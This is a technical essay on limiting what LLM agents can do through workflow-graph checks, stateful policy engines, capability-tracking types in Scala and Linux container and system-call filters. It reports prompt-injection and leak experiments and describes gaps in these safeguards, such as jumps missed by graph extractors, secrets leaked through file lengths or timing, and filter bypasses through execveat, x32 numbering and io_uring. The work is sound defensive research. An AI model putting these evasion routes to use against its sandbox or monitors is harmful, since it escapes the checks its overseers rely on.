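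Xavier and colleagues wrote 15 policies, on matters such as privacy and software deployment, and could express all of them in the language. As they acknowledge, this is weak evidence that the language is sufficient, since they designed both. They also wrote the 18 test workflows, which had 5 to 12 nodes, and deliberately included typical defects. Agentproof found structural defects in five of the workflows, including an email agent whose normal-priority branch stopped after drafting and a brainstorming loop with no exit. Ten of the 18 had no human step. These results show that the checks work, but not how common such defects are.

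In one case, the product search found a path on which an email draft lacked the required human review. Random test runs of that workflow had missed it.

The analysis is fast enough to be practical. On artificial graphs, the structural checks took 0.04 milliseconds for 50 nodes and about 105 milliseconds for 5,000. These times exclude the product search, but for a three-state rule on 5,000 nodes, that search has at most 15,000 pairs to check.

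### Missing edges

Xavier and colleagues prove that if the product search finds no violation, no path through the extracted graph violates the rule. But the graph bounds what the agent can do only if it includes every move the program can make.

LangGraph makes it hard to guarantee that an agent can't take a forbidden sequence of actions. LangChain's *Graph API* documentation says that a step or a tool can return a `Command` object that names the next node, which adds an edge while the program is running. The programmer can annotate a step with its possible destinations, but the documentation says only that this tells LangGraph which edges to draw. Isuru's forum post, *Visualizing graph when using Command object without edges*, reports that nodes the program visits appear unconnected in LangGraph's viewer. LangGraph's validation doesn't help much. *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration*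 (2026), which documents the source code, lists only three checks: no node is orphaned, every declared edge has a real target, and the start has an outgoing edge.

If the drafting step used a `Command` to jump to "send" for urgent messages, an extractor that read only declared edges would miss the jump, produce the guarded graph, and certify a workflow that can send unapproved messages. A sound extractor would add an edge from such a step to every node unless it could work out the possible targets. Agentproof recovered every node and edge in 27 small test programs, but Xavier and colleagues haven't measured how well it recovers them from real programs.

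Agentproof can also miss violations when steps run in parallel. It defines a trace as a single path, but when several edges leave a LangGraph node, the framework can run their destinations at the same time. Suppose a rule forbids opening a connection after reading a file, and one branch reads a file while another opens a connection. No single path contains both steps in that order, so the product search finds no violation, but the real run may break the rule. A sound search would have to follow all active branches together, which can vastly increase the number of states.

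The check also depends on how nodes are labelled. Agentproof identifies a human step in LangGraph by the word "human" in its name. An approval step without that word causes a false alarm. More seriously, a step called `humanize_text` would count as a human step, so the check would pass a workflow that nobody supervises.

### Agents that choose their own order

The coding agent's main loop has no fixed workflow. Its graph has one node that calls the model, with an edge to each tool and back, so the tools can be called in any order. A search for a path that makes a connection after a read almost immediately finds model, read, model, fetch. The graph therefore shows only which tools the agent has, and the unordered set of effects had already established that.

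Sources disagree about how often agents plan at run time rather than follow predefined workflows. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, says run-time planning is dominant in realistic deployments and notes that static analysis can't verify the resulting plans. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 16 of the 20 deployed systems it studied closely followed predefined workflows. The sample is small and the field is changing fast, but the finding suggests that many business agents have a workflow graph worth checking, although a general coding agent needs a different approach.

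### Rules that depend on history

A harness with a free loop can still impose an order if it tracks the automaton's state. Before each call, it computes the state the call would lead to and blocks the call if that state is *violated*. Software that does this is called a stateful policy engine. The model can still propose anything, but the bound now contains only sequences the rule permits, provided no action bypasses the engine.

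*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a shop's customer-service agent. The agent may open an order only after it has successfully looked up a customer who matches the order's owner. If a proposed call breaks a rule, the system makes the model generate another. Enforcement raised conformance with the shop's and an airline's policies from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Both models also completed slightly more tasks.

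To enforce some rules, the harness must remember data as well as events. *Sapien* (2026) describes an agent that must refund a payment and can learn the recipient and the amount only by reading the transaction history. A useful rule lets the agent send money only after listing the transactions, and only to a sender and for an amount on that list.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers such rules commercially in a language called Dogwood. An example in AWS's *Temporal policies* permits a sale of shares only if somebody approved the same sale within the past hour. The engine checks at most the past 24 hours of a single session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. AWS warns that a new session therefore resets any limit on the number of calls. Losing the history is safe under the approval rule, because the engine finds no approval and refuses the sale. But it is dangerous under a rule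 against contacting outsiders after reading confidential data, because the new session has no record that the agent read anything.

Policies with memory can also behave in ways that are easy to miss when reading them. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes an agent that may delete objects A and B once each. The engine checks the agent's permissions in order, first one deletion of B and then one of A, and each deletion uses up the first permission that fits. If the owner widens the first permission to cover either object, deleting A uses up that permission. The agent can then no longer delete B, which was allowed before, but it can delete A a second time, which was forbidden.

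Owners of such policies therefore need a way to check what the policies permit over a whole run. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that Dogwood extends Cedar, an older language that evaluates one request at a time, but that the automated analysis available for Cedar can't be applied to Dogwood's history-dependent conditions.

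### A proof about every sequence

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, November 2026) provides such a check for agents that run shell commands. Tether runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, holds back its network requests, and records its system calls. It translates the calls into eleven kinds of abstract action, such as "read", "copy" and "upload", and lets the changes take effect only if the policy permits the actions.

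The policy depends on two labels for every file and network address, one for confidentiality, from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret, and one for whether its content is trusted. Copying a file copies its labels. If an agent copies a Sensitive inventory into a report through any number of temporary files, the report becomes Sensitive, and Tether blocks an upload that it would have allowed before the copy. In Dogwood, which keeps a log of events but no labels, a precise rule needs a separate pattern for each number of copies.

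Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. An owner states a bad condition, and the theorem is that no sequence of permitted actions, however long, leads to it. The usual method is to find an *inductive invariant*, a statement that is true at the start, stays true after every permitted action, and rules out the bad condition.

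Take the claim that Secret data never enters the agent's context, the material that the model can see. Let *ℓ* be the highest confidentiality label of anything in the context, and let *σ*(*r*) be the label of a file or address *r*. The invariant is

*ℓ* ≤ Sensitive.

The invariant *ℓ* ≤ Sensitive holds at the start by assumption. Only reading a file and receiving data from the network can raise *ℓ*, and both replace it with the higher of *ℓ* and *σ*(*r*). The policy permits them only if *σ*(*r*) ≤ Sensitive, so the new *ℓ* is at most Sensitive. The other nine kinds of action leave *ℓ* unchanged, and a refused action changes nothing. By induction, the invariant holds after any number of actions. Metere's bounded search, by contrast, covers only sessions up to a chosen length.

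This argument covers only labels. Tether's full theorem also covers the data, so its proof has to rule out any sequence that moves Secret data into a file with a lower label.

The policy that Sistla and colleagues verified has 24 rules, plus long lists of exempt paths and hosts. They proved seven invariants for it. One is that an agent that has seen Sensitive or untrusted data can't gain administrator rights, and another is that Sensitive data can reach only local hosts and the application's own services. A language model helped write the proofs, but Lean checks every step, so nobody has to trust the model.

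*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents another engine written in Lean and proves that, for every policy, the program that evaluates the rules agrees with their formal meaning. This theorem rules out bugs in the evaluator, but it holds even when the policy lacks an important rule. Tether's theorem would expose the missing rule if the owner had stated the corresponding invariant.

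Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two coding-agent benchmarks, with and without attacks. They compared Tether with Auto Mode, a feature of Claude Code in which a language model judges each command.

| Benchmark | Guard | Attacks caught | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 | 2.3% |
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Auto Mode | 173 of 199 | 35.3% |
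| MonitoringBenchHonest | Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 164 of 199 | 14.7% |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 | 5.0% |
| LinuxArena | Auto Mode | 142 of 145 | 5.7% |
| LinuxArena | Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 143 of 145 | 1.7% |

The perfect scores overstate how well Tether works. The comparison includes only runs in which Tether could trace and interpret every action, so it leaves out background processes, database queries and attacks that consist of harmful content in a permitted file. The researchers also refined the policy by testing it on benchmark runs, so the results don't show how well it would do on unfamiliar tasks. The proofs don't have this weakness because they cover every sequence of abstract actions, including those that no benchmark contains.

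### What the enforcement point must supply

The enforcement point is the software that intercepts each action and applies the policy's decision. Tether's theorem applies to the sequence of actions that the enforcement point records, so it protects the real files only if that record is correct. If the tracer misses a copy, the file can leave the machine even though the theorem holds. Sistla and colleagues tested the tracer with randomly generated chains of file operations and with an agent they told to evade it. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions as they fixed gaps such as untracked hard links, which are second names for the same file. This is good evidence, but not proof, that the tracer records actions correctly. The guarantee also depends on the kernel, the network proxy and Lean's compiler working correctly, and on the owner labelling the secret files correctly.

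These theorems also assume that actions happen one after another. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a team that has spent 9 of its 10 credits when two agents each ask to spend one more. If the engine checks both requests before either payment goes through, it correctly finds 9 credits spent each time and allows both, bringing the total to 11. Similarly, a person's approval can go out of date while other agents keep spending.

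A limit can fail when simultaneous actions are counted only after they finish. InfoQ recounts an AWS example in which three simultaneous transfers of $2,000 pass a $5,000 limit because the rule counts only completed transfers. A rule that counts requested transfers would block the third. Shivakumar and colleagues likewise deduct a permission before the tool runs, so a failed attempt still uses it up. Peng and Wu require the outcome to match some sequence in which the engine checks each action immediately before it takes effect. Actions that share no budget or other record can still run in parallel. For the rest, the enforcement point has to reserve what an approved action will use, or check again just before the action happens.

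## Can a type system limit the code that an agent writes?

The analyser of harness code could not bound what the coding agent's tests might do, because they may be any program the agent has written. But the harness could analyse that program before running it. This would achieve little in Python, where any line may import a library that opens a file or a connection. It would achieve much more in a language where code can open a file only through an object it has been given, and where the compiler tracks which code holds which objects.

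### References as permissions

In 1966 Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn introduced *capabilities*, unforgeable tokens that give their holder access to a resource. Mark Miller's 2006 dissertation refined this into the object-capability model, in which the tokens are ordinary references to objects in a program. A function that receives a reference to a log file can write to that file. If it receives no other reference, it can't access any other file, because knowing a file's name is not enough to open it.

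An analyst then only has to find out which references a piece of code can reach. This can be hard because a function can carry references from where it was defined. Two functions may both turn text into text, while one also sends the text over a connection it carries. Older capability languages such as E enforce their rules only while the program runs, and a function's type doesn't show what it carries.

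*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) recounts this history and proposes that agents write their code in Scala 3, a general-purpose language whose compiler can record capabilities in types. The paper's system, TACIT, compiles each piece of code the agent submits and runs it only if the compiler accepts it. Otherwise the agent gets the error messages and can try again.

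### Capture sets

In Scala's notation, a value of type T^{x₁, …, xₙ} has the ordinary type T and may use the capabilities x₁ to xₙ. The part in braces is its *capture set*. Suppose `f` is a capability for one file. The compiler infers the capture set of a function that writes to it:

```
(s: String) => f.write(s)     // String ->{f} Unit
```

`Unit` means the function returns no useful value, and `{f}` means calling it may use the file. A function of type `String -> Unit`, with no braces, has an empty capture set. Such a function is *pure*, which means it can compute but can't write a file, print, or open a connection.

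Capture sets are over-approximations, and they form a lattice like the sets of effects in the analysis of harness code, with the empty set at the bottom and {any} at the top. A function can be used where the program expects one with a larger capture set, but not where it expects one with a smaller capture set.

The sets can include capabilities that the code doesn't use. *What's in the Box* (Xu, Bračevac and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a function that only returns `f` without using it but still has `f` in its set. Likewise, code that takes the first of two stored functions may be assigned the capabilities of both. This imprecision caused few problems when the researchers adapted Scala's standard collections library, where about 88% of methods kept their signatures unchanged. That matters for agents because their code relies heavily on libraries.

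Because capabilities appear in types, the compiler can also confine them to one part of a program. TACIT's function `requestFileSystem` creates a capability for a directory, passes it to a block of code, and withdraws it when the block ends. An agent might try to keep the access for later:

```
val later = requestFileSystem("/work") { fs =>
  () => fs.access("notes.txt").read()
}
later()
```

The block returns a function that would read the file after the block ends, and that function has type `() ->{fs} String`. But `later` belongs to the surrounding program, where `fs` doesn't exist, so its type can't mention `fs`. The compiler therefore rejects the program before any of it runs. The compiler caught the same mistake in real agent sessions, for example when an agent tried to return a list of file handles from such a block.

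### Secrets inside a wrapper

A sandbox can't stop every leak. If /work contains a password, the coding agent may read it, and the harness then sends it to the company that hosts the model. The sandbox permits both steps, but the password leaks because data flows from the first to the second.

TACIT can prevent this by returning the contents of designated secret files in a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent can't take the text out. It can only pass a function to the wrapper's `map` method, which applies the function to the hidden text and wraps the result. The method accepts only pure functions:

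```
val secret = readClassified("key.txt")
secret.map(s => s.trim)                // accepted
secret.map(s => { f.write(s); s })     // rejected
```

The last function has type `String ->{f} String`, so its capture set is not empty. The compiler in the benchmark runs rejected agents' attempts to print a GitHub key and to write secret text to a file for the same reason.

If the agent prints a wrapped value, its own model receives only the text "Classified(\*\*\*\*)", while the user's terminal shows the real content. The agent can also send wrapped text to a second, trusted model and get a wrapped answer back. This lets the agent have a confidential contract summarised without its own model seeing the contract or the summary.

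This guarantees that the agent's requests don't depend on the secret, which the bound on traces could not guarantee. If two runs use the same random numbers and differ only in the secret, the model writes the same first program in both, since it has seen nothing that depends on the secret. The program's visible output is also the same, because only pure functions process the secret and their results stay wrapped. The model therefore receives the same text in both runs and writes the same second program, and the same reasoning applies to each later program. The compiler's check supports the claim about visible output for every program it accepts, so the argument needs no assumption about the model.

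The type system can keep wrapped values secret only if the library reveals nothing about them. In TACIT's published interface, agents may write wrapped text to a classified file, and every file has a `size` method that returns an ordinary number. If the library returns that number for classified files too, an agent could write a file whose length encodes one letter of the secret and then read the length. Both steps are correctly typed, so only a check inside the library could stop them.

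### What the language must guarantee

Odersky and colleagues list three properties that the agent's language needs:

- *Capability safety*: code can't forge a capability or evade the requirement to hold one.
- *Capability completeness*: every effect that matters for safety requires a capability, unless the harness contains it at run time.
- *Local purity*: a type can limit a particular computation to certain capabilities, or to none.

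Capability completeness is complete mediation for code in this language. Ordinary Scala has neither it nor capability safety. A type cast, for instance, can relabel a function that writes to `f` as a pure one. TACIT therefore compiles agents' code in *safe mode*, which imposes six restrictions:

1. No unchecked type casts or pattern matches.
2. No features from Scala's module of unsafe capability operations.
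3. No annotations that switch off checks.
4. No reflection.
5. Capture checking stays on and tracks all changes to variables, and the compiler also tracks null values.
6. Code may use global objects and functions only if their own implementation is safe.

The first four prevent code from dropping a capability from a type. The fifth ensures that a function with an empty capture set has no effects, and the last prevents code from using libraries to get around the checks. A harness for agents can ban features such as reflection with little inconvenience, since an agent can rewrite a rejected program within seconds.

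Types still do only part of the work, as the division of labour in TACIT shows:

| Restriction | What enforces it |
|---|---|
| A file capability can't leave its block | The compiler |
| Functions applied to wrapped secrets have no effects | The compiler |
| File paths lie under the requested directory | The library, at run time |
| Commands and network hosts are on the requested list | The library, at run time |
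| The agent's model sees only a placeholder for a secret | The library, at run time |
| Error messages don't carry secrets out | Run-time code that turns errors into ordinary values, which the harness can wrap |

The compiler can't check paths because they are run-time text. The system must therefore trust the compiler with its safe mode, the TACIT library, the run-time system and, if the harness uses one, the second model. That model's service must also keep no memory of earlier requests. The agent's own model, its code and everything it reads may be hostile.

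### Who chooses the capabilities

The types limit a program to the capabilities it holds, but they don't determine which capabilities it gets. In TACIT's published interface, the agent's own code specifies which directory, commands or hosts to request, and every program the agent submits has access to the token needed for these requests. If we assume nothing about the agent's choices, it could request the root directory and every host. The limit on what the agent can do therefore depends on which requests the library refuses.

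The harness's author can avoid this by obtaining the capabilities and letting the agent write only the code that uses them. Odersky and colleagues sketch such a set-up, with one document database and one output file. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, make it the basis of a whole agent. A programmer writes `agent[T](task)` at the point where the program needs a value of type T. When execution gets there, the model writes Scala code for the task, and the compiler checks it as if the programmer had typed it in that place. The variables visible at that point are then the agent's permissions. With TACIT's types, the coding agent's harness might contain this function:

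```
def repair(using FileSystem, Network): Report =
  agent("Repair the program in /work")
```

The caller supplies a file capability for /work and a network capability for the mirror. The agent's code can use both but can't obtain others, as long as the token for new requests is not visible inside `repair`. The author can also split the job into phases and leave `Network` out of every phase after the agent has read a confidential file. The harness can then enforce the order of actions by limiting what is in scope, without keeping a record of past actions.

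Another advantage is that the compiler accepts or rejects each program as a whole. In one of LACUNA's examples, a program subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns text where the caller requires a number. The compiler rejects the program, so the balance stays at 100. A policy engine that checks actions one by one would already have allowed the subtraction. Run-time checks have the same weakness in both systems. If a check rejects a forbidden path halfway through a program, the earlier effects remain.

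Capture checking and safe mode are optional in LACUNA. Zhao and colleagues recommend safe mode because code outside it can use reflection or start an external program without holding any capability.

### How the systems performed

Odersky and colleagues tested the wrapper on a small software project whose secret directory held passwords, a database and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 prompt injections, for 120 trials. In another 11 trials, the user asked for the secrets directly or posed as someone entitled to them. They ran each of two models through all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets wrapped and once with them as plain text.

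| Model | Secrets | Injection trials without a leak | Malicious requests without a leak | Total without a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Wrapped | 120 of 120 | 11 of 11 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Plain text | 120 of 120 | 9 of 11 | 98.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Wrapped | 120 of 120 | 11 of 11 | 100% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Plain text | 117 of 120 | 3 of 11 | 91.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every injection even without the wrapper, so its results with and without the wrapper differed only on the 11 malicious requests, by two leaks. The evidence from MiniMax M2.5 is stronger, but most of the difference again comes from the malicious requests. The experiment also counted a leak only if secret content appeared in the agent's output, so it would have missed a letter encoded in a file's length. The experiment is a useful test of the implementation, but the case for the wrapper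 depends on the compiler's check.

The wrapper didn't make the agents less useful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 99.2% of the ordinary tasks with it and 83.3% without it. MiniMax M2.5 completed 90.0% with it and 88.3% without it. Odersky and colleagues suspect that Claude's large gap is partly an artefact, because Claude often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

Both groups also measured whether agents perform worse when they write typed Scala. Both used τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, and Odersky and colleagues added SWE-bench Lite, which consists of real software bugs.

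| System and benchmark | Model | Solved with ordinary tool calls | Solved with typed Scala |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACIT, τ²-bench airline | gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 45.2% |
| TACIT, τ²-bench airline | MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% |
| TACIT, τ²-bench airline | DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% |
| TACIT, τ²-bench retail | gpt-oss-120b | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| TACIT, τ²-bench retail | MiniMax M2.5 | 75.1% | 77.5% |
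| TACIT, τ²-bench retail | DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| TACIT, SWE-bench Lite | MiniMax M2.5 | 43.3% | 41.7% |
| LACUNA, τ²-bench, four domains | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.0% | 76.0% |
| LACUNA, τ²-bench, four domains | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 33.2% | 29.1% |

The TACIT scores suggest that writing typed code doesn't hurt an agent's performance in customer service and hurts it only a little in programming. But the published tool signatures for the airline and retail tasks include no capabilities, so the scores on those tasks reflect the effect of writing Scala, not of working under restrictions. The LACUNA scores are less encouraging. Zhao and colleagues describe a score of 76.0% as on par with the ordinary agent's, although it is 14 points lower. Programs that the compiler rejects do no damage, but they don't help the customer either. In the retail domain, the compiler rejected 22.4% of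 what DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote. For the weaker Gemini model, the rejection rate ranged from 3.2% in retail to 89% in telecommunications.

Both groups also adapted AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides prompt injections in the data of a simulated bank, office, chat service and travel agency. With TACIT, the benchmark counted one of 1,926 attacks as a success. A user had asked to book one hotel, and the attacker had planted a recommendation for another in the first hotel's reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, and the benchmark's text search found the other hotel's name. No rule forbade showing public reviews to the user, so this was a scoring problem rather than a failure of the type system.

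The AgentDojo result may be weak evidence about pure functions, however. According to the agent's instructions for this test, effects inside functions passed to `map` happen immediately, and the agent should put them where it wants them. The adapted tools therefore seem to accept functions that the strict wrapper would reject. If so, the main protection was that the model writing the code never read the untrusted text.

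The protection also reduced task completion for one of the two models. With o4-mini, the TACIT agent completed 52.9% of the office tasks and 47.6% of the chat tasks, compared with 81.4% and 68.6% for CaMeL, a system that tracks at run time where data came from.

With LACUNA, 8 of 1,898 attacks succeeded. Zhao and colleagues point out that the types don't stop an attacker from getting the model to misuse a capability granted for the task. The compiler enforces the scope the programmer sets, but it can't tell whether that scope is wider than the task needs.

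### Code that the compiler takes on trust

Safe mode would be of little use if agents could call only libraries written entirely in safe mode, so programmers can exempt library code from the restrictions by marking it with the annotation `@assumeSafe`. In an example from Scala's documentation, a marked object asks the user for confirmation and then calls an unchecked mail program. Agents can send email only through this object. VirtusLab's *safe scala an introduction* explains that the agent's own code may not contain the annotation, since the agent could otherwise exempt itself.

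The compiler doesn't check that code marked as safe is actually safe. Odersky and colleagues describe a cache that stores the results of a pure function in a hidden variable. The cache is harmless if the variable holds only earlier results, but the programmer has to establish that by hand or with a formal proof. The compiler also has a built-in list of standard library code that it assumes is safe, including most of Scala's main package.

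The version of that library that Xu and colleagues adapted in 2025 contained five unsafe casts and 25 places where the programmers removed a capture set by assertion. One of these concerns a list of iterators, which are objects that produce items one at a time. Adding an iterator that reads a file changes the list in place and returns a new reference whose type includes the file. The old reference still works, and a program can use it to reach the file even though its type doesn't list the file. A function can't be guaranteed pure if its capture set omits a capability in this way. The researchers acknowledge that this is unsafe and accepted it for compatibility with existing code.

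### What the proofs cover

In 2025 the same researchers, Xu and colleagues, used Lean to prove that well-typed programs in a small core language with capture sets don't get stuck, and that certain capabilities can't leave their scope. They also translated a language closer to Scala into this core, but proved that step only on paper. They had redesigned the type system's foundations partly because an earlier version of the Scala checker contained several soundness errors.

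*System Capybara* (Xu, Bračevac and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem closer to what a bound requires. The theorem, also checked in Lean, has the form *T* ⊆ *B*: a well-typed program accesses only the memory locations that its capture set authorises. *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) adds a Lean proof of effect safety for a language whose types can also refer to whole kinds of capability.

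These theorems concern idealised languages. The language in *System Capybara* leaves out classes and exceptions, which agents' programs use constantly. No proof connects it to the compiler that checks those programs, so a bug in the compiler could let through a program that the theory forbids. Odersky and colleagues add that nobody has yet proved that safe mode provides capability safety and local purity. Scala's introduction to capture checking calls the feature "still highly experimental and unstable".

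*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) narrows this gap by giving up the check before execution. Its harness is an interpreter that labels every value and passes the labels on as the program runs. The security theorems, proved in Lean, apply to the interpreter that executes the agent's code. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, two of 1,296 attacks still succeeded.

### Effects outside the language

The types don't cover how long a computation takes. A pure function could finish at once if a password begins with "a" and run for ten seconds otherwise, and whoever hosts the agent's model could measure the delay. Odersky and colleagues exclude such covert channels from their guarantee.

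External programs are the bigger gap for a coding agent. Once a Scala program starts another program, the compiler's guarantee no longer applies, and the only remaining limit is the list of permitted commands. If TACIT grants a request to run Python, a one-line script can print a secret file as ordinary, unwrapped text. Odersky and colleagues advise permitting only specific safe commands, such as `git diff` and Scala's build tool `sbt`, and adding a sandbox where security is critical.

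Even those two commands are safe only if the agent can't edit the files that configure them. The build tool executes the project's build file, which is itself a program, and `git diff` can start another program named in the repository's configuration. An agent that can write to these files can therefore run any code. The same is true of the tests in /work, which need not be in Scala, so the container still has to limit what they can do.

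## What do container and operating-system settings allow?

The container's settings limit the coding agent's tests to a set of permitted effects, *K*. An analyst can work out *K* without reading the tests, because a program by itself can only compute in its own memory. To open a file, start another program or send data, it must make a *system call*, a numbered request to the kernel, which is the core of the operating system. Linux has several hundred system calls, and the container's settings determine which of them succeed and on which resources.

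### From settings to a set of effects

Suppose the harness starts each test run with this Docker command:

```
docker run --user 1000 --read-only \
  --mount type=bind,src=/work,dst=/work \
  --cap-drop ALL --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --network mirror-only --memory 4g --pids-limit 256 \
  test-image run-tests
```

| Mechanism | Where it comes from | Constraint on the tests |
|---|---|---|
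| Namespaces | Docker's defaults | They can refer only to the container's own processes, network interfaces and mounts |
| Mounts | `--read-only`, `--mount` | The only host directory in view is /work, and the rest of the file system is a read-only image |
| Linux privileges | `--user`, `--cap-drop`, `no-new-privileges` | They start without administrator powers and can't gain them by running a privileged program |
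| System-call filter | Docker's defaults | The kernel refuses calls that are not on a list |
| Resource limits | `--memory`, `--pids-limit` | They can use at most 4 GB of memory and 256 processes |
| Network rules | `--network` | They can connect only to the mirror, if the rules behind this name are right |

(Linux calls its privileges "capabilities", but they have nothing to do with the object references that Scala's types track.)

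Namespaces change what names refer to. Inside the container, /etc/passwd is a file in the image and process 1 is the container's own first process. The analyst therefore has to describe effects in terms of the host's files and connections, whatever the program inside calls them.

An effect occurs only if every mechanism permits it, so

*K* = *K*(names) ∩ *K*(mounts) ∩ *K*(privileges) ∩ *K*(filter) ∩ *K*(network).

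If the analyst can't work out one of these sets, replacing it with ⊤ makes the analysis less precise but keeps it sound. The formula omits resource limits because they restrict the total over a run instead of excluding any kind of effect. The two limits in the command stop a test from exhausting the machine's memory, but not from filling the disk that holds /work.

Each set still has to be correct, and Linux privileges are easy to misread. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), the documentation of a Linux feature for restricting programs, notes that a process needs no privilege to create a user namespace and gains every privilege inside it. On its own, `--cap-drop ALL` therefore does not stop a process from gaining privileges later. In the running example, the system-call filter prevents this, because Docker's default list does not let containers without administrator powers create new namespaces.

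### A system-call filter, line by line

A system-call filter is a small program that the kernel runs before each call. Its 64-byte input contains the call's number, a code for the processor architecture, the address of the instruction that made the call, and six arguments. According to the Linux man-pages' *seccomp(2)*, a filter may have at most 4,096 instructions. Its jumps only go forward, so it can't loop and always finishes within 4,096 steps.

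The manual's own example blocks a single call. Set to block `execve`, which starts another program, it amounts to this:

```
0  load the architecture code
1  if it is not x86-64, go to 7
2  load the call number
3  if it is above 0x3FFFFFFF, go to 7
4  if it is not 59 (execve), go to 6
5  refuse the call
6  allow the call
7  kill the process
```

This filter has four paths, one of which ends in "allow". The filter allows exactly those x86-64 calls whose number is at most 0x3FFFFFFF and is not 59. An analyser can determine this without widening and without false alarms. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns programs in general, and filter programs like this one are far simpler.

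Lines 1 and 3 are needed because the same processor accepts calls under several numbering schemes. Line 1 stops a program from switching to the 32-bit scheme, in which `execve` has a different number. Line 3 stops it from using the x32 scheme, which shares the x86-64 architecture code but sets an extra bit in the call number.

An exact list of accepted system call numbers bounds a program's effects only if someone knows what each call does. This filter still lets a program start others through `execveat` (number 322), which does the same job as `execve`. Rules that check arguments can also fail. When a call takes a 32-bit number, the kernel ignores the upper half of the 64-bit register, but the filter receives all of it. A rule that forbids the value 5 by comparing the whole register therefore misses values that have 5 in the lower half and anything other than zero in the upper half, which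 the kernel reads as 5.

A process passes its filters on to every process it starts. If several filters apply, the kernel applies the strictest result, so the permitted calls are the intersection of the sets each filter allows. A test that installs its own filter can therefore only restrict itself further.

### Telling one path from another

The call that opens a file passes the memory address of the path's text, and a filter can't read what is stored there, so it can't distinguish opening /work/app.py from opening /etc/passwd. It can check the argument that specifies reading or writing, but if it allows any file to be opened for reading, it contributes (read, ⊤) to the bound. The call that opens a connection also passes its destination as a memory address, so a filter can't distinguish the mirror from other destinations.

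This restriction is deliberate, because if a filter could read the path, another thread of the same program could change the path after the check and before the kernel used it. The coding agent's harness has the same problem when a background process replaces a file with a link. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* says that system-call filtering "isn't a sandbox" and recommends other mechanisms for rules about what a program may do with its data.

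Mounts restore most of the lost precision, because a program can't open a file that is not in its view. Landlock adds finer distinctions among the files that are in view. A Landlock rule attaches rights, such as reading or creating files, to a directory and everything below it. The kernel applies the rule to the file it has actually found, which leaves no text for another thread to swap. Rules come in layers. Within a layer, one matching rule is enough to grant access, but every layer has to grant it:

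allowed = ⋂ over layers ( ⋃ over the rules in a layer ( what the rule grants ) )

An analyser can evaluate this expression directly from the rules.

Salaün lists operations that Landlock can't yet restrict, including changing a file's permissions or owner. Files that the program opened before the restriction took effect are exempt, and network rules refer to port numbers, not addresses. If Landlock were the coding agent's only sandbox, a test could still change the permissions of any file owned by the user running the test, which a read-only mount would prevent.

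### What happens when the kernel gains a feature

New versions of the Linux kernel often add system calls, so an update can invalidate a bound on what an agent can do. If an allow-list names only calls that the current kernel supports, it permits the same calls after the update, and the bound still holds. A deny-list permits every call it does not name, so after the update it also permits any new calls, which no earlier analysis can have considered.

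A filter that blocks specific system calls can stop working when the kernel gains a new one. Linux added `execveat` in 2015, so a filter from 2014 that blocked only `execve` prevented a program from starting others until somebody updated the kernel. Lists of forbidden shell commands have the same weakness. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews an experiment called ShellSieve, in which a language model proposed ways around 1,709 such lists from GitHub and a sandbox tested the proposed bypasses. Depending on the kind of bypass, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile.

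Docker uses an allow-list that leaves out around 44 of more than 300 system calls. People have to update this list as the kernel gains new calls. In one update, Moby (2022), the open-source project behind Docker, reviewed the calls that four kernel versions had introduced. It allowed three of them for all programs and reserved two for programs with administrator powers. Until such an update arrives, software that needs a new call may fail. When programs began to use `clone3`, a newer call for starting processes, one user complained on GitHub of months of problems before a fix was released. Such failures are a drawback of denying calls by default, but they are the right kind of failure for a bound, because the missing rule broke programs without letting any new effect through.

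An allow-list of system calls remains a reliable bound only while the allowed calls keep permitting the same operations. The `io_uring` interface breaks this condition. A program writes a batch of requests into memory that it shares with the kernel, which carries them out. The filter can inspect the call that submits the batch but not the requests, and kernel developers keep adding kinds of request. A commenter on LWN's *Operations restrictions for io_uring* (2020) noted that Docker had added the interface to its allow-list the year before. By version 25.0 Docker's default list blocked it again, a user reported in GitHub's *io_uring is blocked by the default seccomp profile*. The package manager Lix also blocks the whole interface because, according to its *Block io_uring in the Linux sandbox*, a sandbox can't allow the operations selectively and new ones appear routinely.

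Tools that test a sandbox from within can similarly overlook some system calls. In *am i still contained*, raesene (2025) ran a checker inside a container. It listed 54 blocked calls but none from `io_uring`, although Docker blocks them, so the sandbox looked weaker than it was. Computing the bound from the filter itself is still safer than computing it from a list of calls that somebody thought to try.

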